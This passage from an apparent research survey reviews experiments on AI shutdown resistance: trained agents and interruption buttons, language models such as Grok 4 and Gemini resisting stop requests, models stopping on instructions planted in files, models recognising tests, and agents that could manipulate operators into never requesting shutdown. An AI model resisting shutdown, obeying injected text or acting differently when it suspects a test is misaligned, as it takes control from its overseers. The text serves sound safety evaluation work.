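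The experiments also varied the payoffs, offering a coin worth 1 for one length of life and a coin worth between 0.01 and 100 for the other. With DReST, neutrality stayed above 0.5 whenever the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. This range is much wider than the 11% calculated earlier for two rounds, probably because the penalty for repeating a length builds up over many more rounds. But an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length 89% of the time.

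This resembles the curve from the first test, but the researchers trained ten new agents for each coin value. The results therefore show how unequal payoffs affect training, not how a trained agent responds when one of its options improves. The researchers planned to train a single agent on several gridworlds, which would let them test directly for a preference gap.

Before anyone tried to train neutrality, researchers compared how existing algorithms handled interruptions. In the 2017 environment by Leike and colleagues, an agent can take a direct route with a 50% chance of interruption, or a longer route over a button that disables the interruption.

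Thornley and colleagues report that Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, allowed the interruption, while A2C learned to resist it. This difference matches what theory predicts for the two kinds of algorithm. However, Orseau and Armstrong's proof covers interruptions that override the agent's actions, and this one held the agent in place. Since both algorithms had the same rewards, testers can't predict from the reward function alone how an agent will treat its button.

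### Stop requests to current language models

Most evidence about current language models comes from asking them to stop, and the results depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. In the maths experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 72% of runs even when instructed to comply. According to Thorstad, the rate fell only to 67% when the model was told to comply even if shutdown interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when the model was told that this instruction took priority over all others.

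Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was to request the task that would shut it down. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with the original instructions, 84% after a warning that it should allow shutdown, and 100% when the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. Compliance stayed at 100% even when they told the model they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one.

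With the original instructions, the model also complied every time if shutdown came after it had submitted its answers, so its resistance seems to have come from the unfinished task rather than a drive to survive. The researchers accept that the model could still have a mild preference for self-preservation, but consider this environment too noisy to measure it. One reader objected that the models may recognise that avoiding shutdown would help them, but give the instruction more weight.

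The experiment is limited because a clear instruction can strongly favor compliance. A result of 100% compliance shows only that the instruction outweighs any opposing preference. To measure that preference, testers would have to weaken the instruction, or raise the reward for finishing the task, until the model began to resist.

Biyani and colleagues tested newer models in more varied settings. They inserted stop requests at ten points in each recorded session, using six different wordings, and gave the models a tool to verify the operator's signature. With this tool, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply no more than 0.3% of the time in any setting. Without it, Fable 5's failure rate on command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen 3.8 27B's rose from 11.7% to 47.5%.

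Doubt about who sent the request explains only some of the resistance. In recorded developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the tool confirmed the signature. The wording mattered too. On command-line tasks without the tool, models failed to comply 31% of the time when the request cited a nearly exhausted token budget, and 3% when it cited a human overseer's order to halt. Kimi K3 treated one budget warning as a reason to finish its work quickly.

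The timing of the request had no consistent effect on non-compliance. On software-repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro's non-compliance rose from 1.6% near the start of a session to 6.1% near the end. On command-line tasks, Qwen's fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because Qwen called the request suspicious less often. Testing at only one point in a task could therefore give a misleading rate.

Some models rarely resist stop requests because they will stop for almost anyone. The researchers planted stop requests in files and query results, where an agent should ignore them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, and Fable 5 stopped in one. On command-line tasks without the tool, Gemini had failed to comply with only 4% of genuine requests. The rate of resistance therefore depends on how readily a model trusts a message as well as how strongly it favours continuing.

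### Why low resistance does not establish indifference

These tests measure what a model does after a stop request, while indifference concerns whether it tries to affect the chance of getting one. An agent can comply fully without being indifferent. Once its shutdown button is pressed, the agent designed by Soares and colleagues maximises its shutdown utility even if its compensation term is badly wrong, so it would pass a compliance test even though it might have accepted a loss to prevent the press. Biyani and colleagues note that their evaluation would count an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where an agent could tamper with it.

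A very low rate of resistance may be evidence against indifference. If stopping and continuing were worth exactly the same to a model when it was asked to stop, its choice would depend on its tie-breaking rule and might change with the order or wording of the options. Consistent compliance suggests that the model prefers to comply or that its tie-breaking rule favours stopping. Testers could distinguish these explanations by adding a small bonus for continuing.

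Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of its non-compliant runs, and in 89% of the non-compliant runs where it had received a warning. Biyani and colleagues used two other language models to estimate the probability that their transcripts came from tests. The average was 95% to 98% for benchmark tasks and 79% for recorded developer sessions, close to the 81% for transcripts of real use. Developer sessions therefore seem better suited to shutdown tests, though the models being tested may respond to different clues from the models judging the transcripts.

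Biyani and colleagues also caution that they tested only goals the models received in their prompts. A model that acquired a different goal in training might resist more strongly. The paid-influence test has the same weakness, because the model gains or loses only points on an assigned task. A model whose own goal gave those points little weight could refuse every offer and still give up a great deal to keep running when that goal was at stake.
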